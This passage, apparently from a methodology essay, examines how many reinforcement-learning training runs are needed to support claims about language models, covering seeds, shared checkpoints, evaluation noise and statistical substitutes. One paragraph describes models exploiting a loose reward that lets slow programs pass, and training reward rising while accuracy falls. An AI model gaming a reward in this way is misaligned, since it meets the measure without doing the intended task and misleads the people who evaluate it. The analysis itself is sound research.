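An agent that wanders at random will reach each object first about half the time, and so will a competent agent with no preference. The researcher should therefore report competence separately from preference, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with episode length.

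A few runs can also agree by chance. If training is equally likely to produce either of two preferences, three runs will all have the same preference 25% of the time, five runs 6%, and ten runs 0.2%. Measures of behaviour can also vary as much between runs as scores do. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly behaviour depended on a particular factor in three runs trained to maximise accuracy and obtained 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so a single run could have suggested an effect in either direction.

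Reports should give each run's choices in each test, since an average of 50% across runs could come from agents with opposite preferences or from agents with none. The tests also need to vary more than one cue, because agents that respond the same way to a red line may respond differently to a green one.

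## Can the criterion be applied to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers can apply the criterion to language models, but agreement between runs is weaker evidence there than it is for agents trained from scratch. A maze agent, for example, starts each run from new random weights. Runs of a language model all start from the same network, pretrained on a vast amount of text and often then trained on worked examples, so they share whatever abilities and biases it had before reinforcement learning began.

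### What a new seed changes

During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt. A new seed changes the order of the prompts and the random draws that produce the answers, but it does not affect pretraining. It may also change the starting values of some added weights. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original network and trains small extra matrices, which need random starting values.

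The starting network matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already gives occasionally. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on programming and computer-terminal tasks. One version had already been trained on records of a stronger model's work, and its average success rate rose from 15.1% to 21.7%. The other had not, and its rate rose from 2.7% to 3.6%. Running more seeds from one of these starting points would not have shown how much the other version improved.

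The variance model for the maze agents can be extended with a term for the starting network. With n<sub>b</sub> starting networks and n<sub>s</sub> runs from each, and leaving out the noise of testing, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{start}}}{n_b} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_b n_s}$$

If all the runs start from one network, n<sub>b</sub> is 1 and adding more runs doesn't reduce the first term. A team that always trains from the same checkpoint can ignore that term because its claim about the procedure covers only that checkpoint, but anyone who recommends the method for other models can't ignore it.

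In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained four different starting networks, from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, on the same examples of reasoning in Greek. All four then reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of Greek questions. When the instructions said to reason in English instead, two of the models complied on 62.5% and 44.8% of questions, and the two NVIDIA models never did. The models learned by imitating examples, without rewards, and only one trained version of each was released, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, testing several seeds of the OpenAI model alone would not have revealed that other models might ignore the instruction completely.

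Runs from a shared checkpoint may also stay close to one another. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs, starting from one fine-tuned checkpoint and varying the reward. They then combined the weights of two trained models, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

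When α is between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average. In a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while reasoning, these averages solved about as many hard problems as the two originals, and so did combinations with α as low as −0.5 or as high as 1.5. If the two runs had produced unrelated solutions, a mixture of their weights would probably not have worked at all.

### Three runs that agreed and three that did not

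Two studies from 2026 compared several training runs and also give some idea of how much of the spread came from testing.

| | Raoof and colleagues | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | reinforcement learning on programming tasks | imitation of worked examples in Greek |
| Differences between runs | number of training steps; learning rate in one run | seed only |
| Average scores | 21.7%, 21.2%, 19.7% | 76.2%, 68.7%, 76.4% |
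| Standard deviation | 1.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Random draws in testing | yes, three attempts per task | no |

Raoof and colleagues call their three runs near-replicates. All three started from the same checkpoint and used the same tasks and algorithm. The main model came from step 45 of its run, another came from a 10-step version, and the third used a different learning rate. However, the published settings list that same rate for the main run, so it isn't clear how much the runs differed. The scores in the table cover three benchmarks that the team used during development. On five others that it had set aside, the run averages ranged from 26.5% to 28.5%.

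Luck in testing may explain nearly all of this spread. Based on the published standard errors, three equally good models would have averages with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the observed figure is 1.1. When the team tested the main checkpoint twice, the two results differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 on one with only 50 tasks. Raoof and colleagues conclude that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from testing, much as Chakma and colleagues found for the labels on maths prompts.

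The averages also hide some differences between the runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. The run that scored 8.6% did best on another benchmark, so its average looked typical.

The Greek study found a much larger spread, 7.7 points, with a cleaner design. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6 model three times with the same examples and settings. The seed changed only the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples. In testing, the model always produced the most probable next word, and when the team regenerated 5,156 answers from one of its released models, all of them matched the originals. The spread therefore reflects differences in training.

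Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points. This error comes from the choice of 1,000 test questions, so repeating the test with the same questions would not reveal it. All three runs answered the same questions, so the sampling error didn't contribute to the differences between them. The comparison is also loose because it sets the range of three scores against the margin of error of a single score.

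Much of the bad run's shortfall came from how the model answered. It left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Its logic score was 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace such swings in logic scores to a shift in the model's default answer. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and unknown statements hardly changed, so a low score of this kind is weak evidence that the model reasons badly.

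Other behaviour was almost the same in all three runs. Every run reasoned in Greek, with a typical length between 132 and 152 words. The three seeds could therefore support a claim about the language of reasoning while undermining one about accuracy.

The papers don't establish why one set of runs varied more than the other. Learning from rewards and imitating examples may differ in stability. The Greek score also depended heavily on the answer line, whereas programming benchmarks mostly run automatic tests on the finished work. The difference may also be due to chance, because three runs give a poor estimate of spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the Greek standard deviation, and the same calculation for the programming runs gives 0.6 to 6.7. A standard test comparing the two variances gives a p-value of about 0.11.

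### Seeds that only repeat the test

Papers on language models often report results "over several seeds" without training any model more than once. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, say explicitly that their seeds are evaluation seeds. They took models that other teams had released and asked each one the same questions again with new random draws.

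One of the tests, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Over 20 repeats on this and two other maths tests, the standard deviation of a single model's score was between 5 and 15 points, and it was largest on the tests with few questions. A team that ran the test only once could easily have mistaken a lucky score for an improvement in the model.

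Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested a range of models with the same software and suitable prompts. All the models below except the starting model were trained with reinforcement learning. The figures are means and standard deviations over ten evaluations.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
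| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several maths tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They judge that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. The new tests changed the prompts, software and hardware as well as adding repetition, so repetition alone doesn't explain why the gains shrank. In a separate check, one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

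Some of the verdicts may be too harsh. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the gains fall within the range of the starting model's own scores, but an average of ten evaluations is much more precise than a single evaluation. FastCuRL's lead on the 2025 exam is 4.7 points with a standard error of about 2.0, so part of its gain is probably real. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the smaller lead on the newer exam as a sign of overfitting.

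Larger gains remained when the starting model had only been pretrained. Oat-Zero, which started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, improved from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 maths problems and from 20.7% to 28.0% on the 2024 exam, but its score on the 2025 exam stayed at about 9%.

These are all policy claims about particular released weights. The ten evaluations of DeepScaleR are good evidence that it beats its starting model on these exams, but they don't measure how often its training recipe would produce such a model.

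### What three training runs can show

Three training runs per method can be enough to detect a gap between two methods, but only if each method's runs have similar scores. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) reports that a new way of assigning rewards to agents that search for information scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a standard method on Qwen3-8B, with the same computing budget. Suppose a team trained three models with each method and found a gap of that size. If scores within each method had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as in the near-replicates, the gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points and would just be significant. If the standard deviation were 4.4 points, as in the Greek runs, the margin would be about 10 points and the gap would not be significant.

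Kirouane and Petrocheilos made a similar calculation for their own comparisons. They would need about 11 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting their largest difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points.

Near-replicates can also show which parts of a ranking to trust. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of training tasks, with one run for each. The best source scored 21.7% and the next 17.4%. The three near-replicates all used the best source and averaged 20.9%, which reduces its lead from 4.3 points to about 3.4. The sources in third to seventh place scored between 15.1% and 16.2%, so a second run of each could easily change their order.

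A pattern across many runs can be more convincing than a small gap in scores. Zheng and colleagues trained their programming models with six versions of the reward. The loosest tested each program only on small inputs, so a slow program that tries every possibility could pass. Each stricter version added larger inputs. The share of problems solved hardly changed, but on hard problems, models trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory and more that gave wrong answers.

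The same trade-off appeared whether the models could only reason, could run code, or had a whole terminal. Zheng and colleagues also report that it persisted across random seeds in both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, which had different pretraining. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain a pattern that recurs so widely.

The same result also shows why high scores across seeds may not mean that the model has learned the task. The intended task is to write programs that are correct and fast enough, but a loose reward measures only part of this. If a team trained and tested only on small inputs, the model could score well under every seed without the team noticing that some programs are too slow on larger inputs. With only three seeds, the team would probably miss a rare fault too.

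### Substitutes for repeated training

Repeating a full training run takes a lot of computation. The main run in the OpenThoughts-Agent project, which Raoof and colleagues describe, used 24 graphics processors for about 46 hours, or roughly 1,100 processor-hours, to train an 8-billion-parameter model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the published frontier as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on dozens of processors for two weeks.

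Outsiders often can't repeat a language model's training, however much money they have. Raoof and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek V4. Anyone can download its weights and test the model as often as they like, but outsiders can't retrain it because the accompanying paper, with more than 50 pages on the design and training, has only two paragraphs on the training data. A single score for a released model also doesn't show whether its developer trained it once or chose it from several attempts.

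Researchers can use other evidence instead, and each kind supports different claims.

| Substitute | Policy claim | Procedure claim | Task claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated evaluation of one checkpoint | strong support | no support beyond one success | support only if the tests change the conditions |
| Several checkpoints of one run | helps to choose a checkpoint | little support, since all share one history | can show when a shortcut appears |
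| Repeated runs of a smaller model | no direct support for the large model | support at the smaller scale | can suggest which shortcuts to test for |

Repeated evaluation should include more questions as well as more attempts at each. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations for small tests such as the 30-question AIME, but however many evaluations are run, they only measure performance on those 30 questions.

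Several checkpoints from one run can show whether its success lasts. In OpenThoughts-Agent's main run, the training reward peaked at 0.51 near step 35 and later collapsed to 0.14. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Held-out tests at regular intervals would expose such a decline in accuracy, whereas the training reward alone would suggest progress.

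But checkpoints are poor replacements for new seeds because they resemble one another. If the scores of k checkpoints each have variance σ² across possible runs, and any two checkpoints of the same run have correlation ρ, their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k - 1)\rho\bigr]$$

With four checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the mean is 0.925σ², so averaging them gives about as much information about the procedure as 1.08 independent runs. Even with a correlation of 0.5, four checkpoints give only as much information as 1.6 independent runs.

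Repeated runs of a smaller model vary the seed, so they can support a claim about the training procedure for that model. Applying the result to a larger model requires assuming that it holds at that scale. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the trade-off between slow and wrong programs appeared only on hard problems for the 32-billion-parameter model, but already on medium ones for the 7-billion-parameter model. A team that copied the smaller experiment exactly might have looked for the effect at the wrong difficulty. Raoof and colleagues also leave open whether their reinforcement learning recipe would work at 32 billion parameters.

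Researchers can sometimes use old runs instead of new ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos pooled 15 models from their project. Six were trained only on examples with written-out reasoning, and nine also had a second phase of training on ordinary conversations and direct answers. The first group averaged 73.6% and the second 66.7% (p = 0.0008). This is better evidence about the training recipe than a single pair of runs, but the versions of the training data also varied. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared only models trained on the same version, the p-value rose to 0.125, partly because few such comparisons were possible.

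A control run can help when a team can do only one run per condition. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later used reinforcement learning to stop their Greek model from leaving out the answer line. Four runs had the same seed, prompts and training order. In three of them the reward included points for the answer line, and in the fourth it was random. Before training, 24.1% of answers lacked the line. This fell to 2.5%, 5.6% and 2.8% in the three runs that rewarded it, but only to 22.1% with random rewards.

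The random-reward control matters because of the shared pretraining. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite earlier research in which random rewards produced most of the apparent gain in models of the same family, presumably by bringing out abilities the models already had. If random rewards had also removed the fault, success under many seeds would not have shown that the model learned from the intended reward. The claim about the procedure is less certain because of the shared seed, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos call the results existence proofs. They make no claim about an accuracy gain of about 3.5 points, because it falls within the 7.7-point range between their earlier seeds. However, that range comes from training on examples, and the range for reinforcement learning could be narrower or wider.
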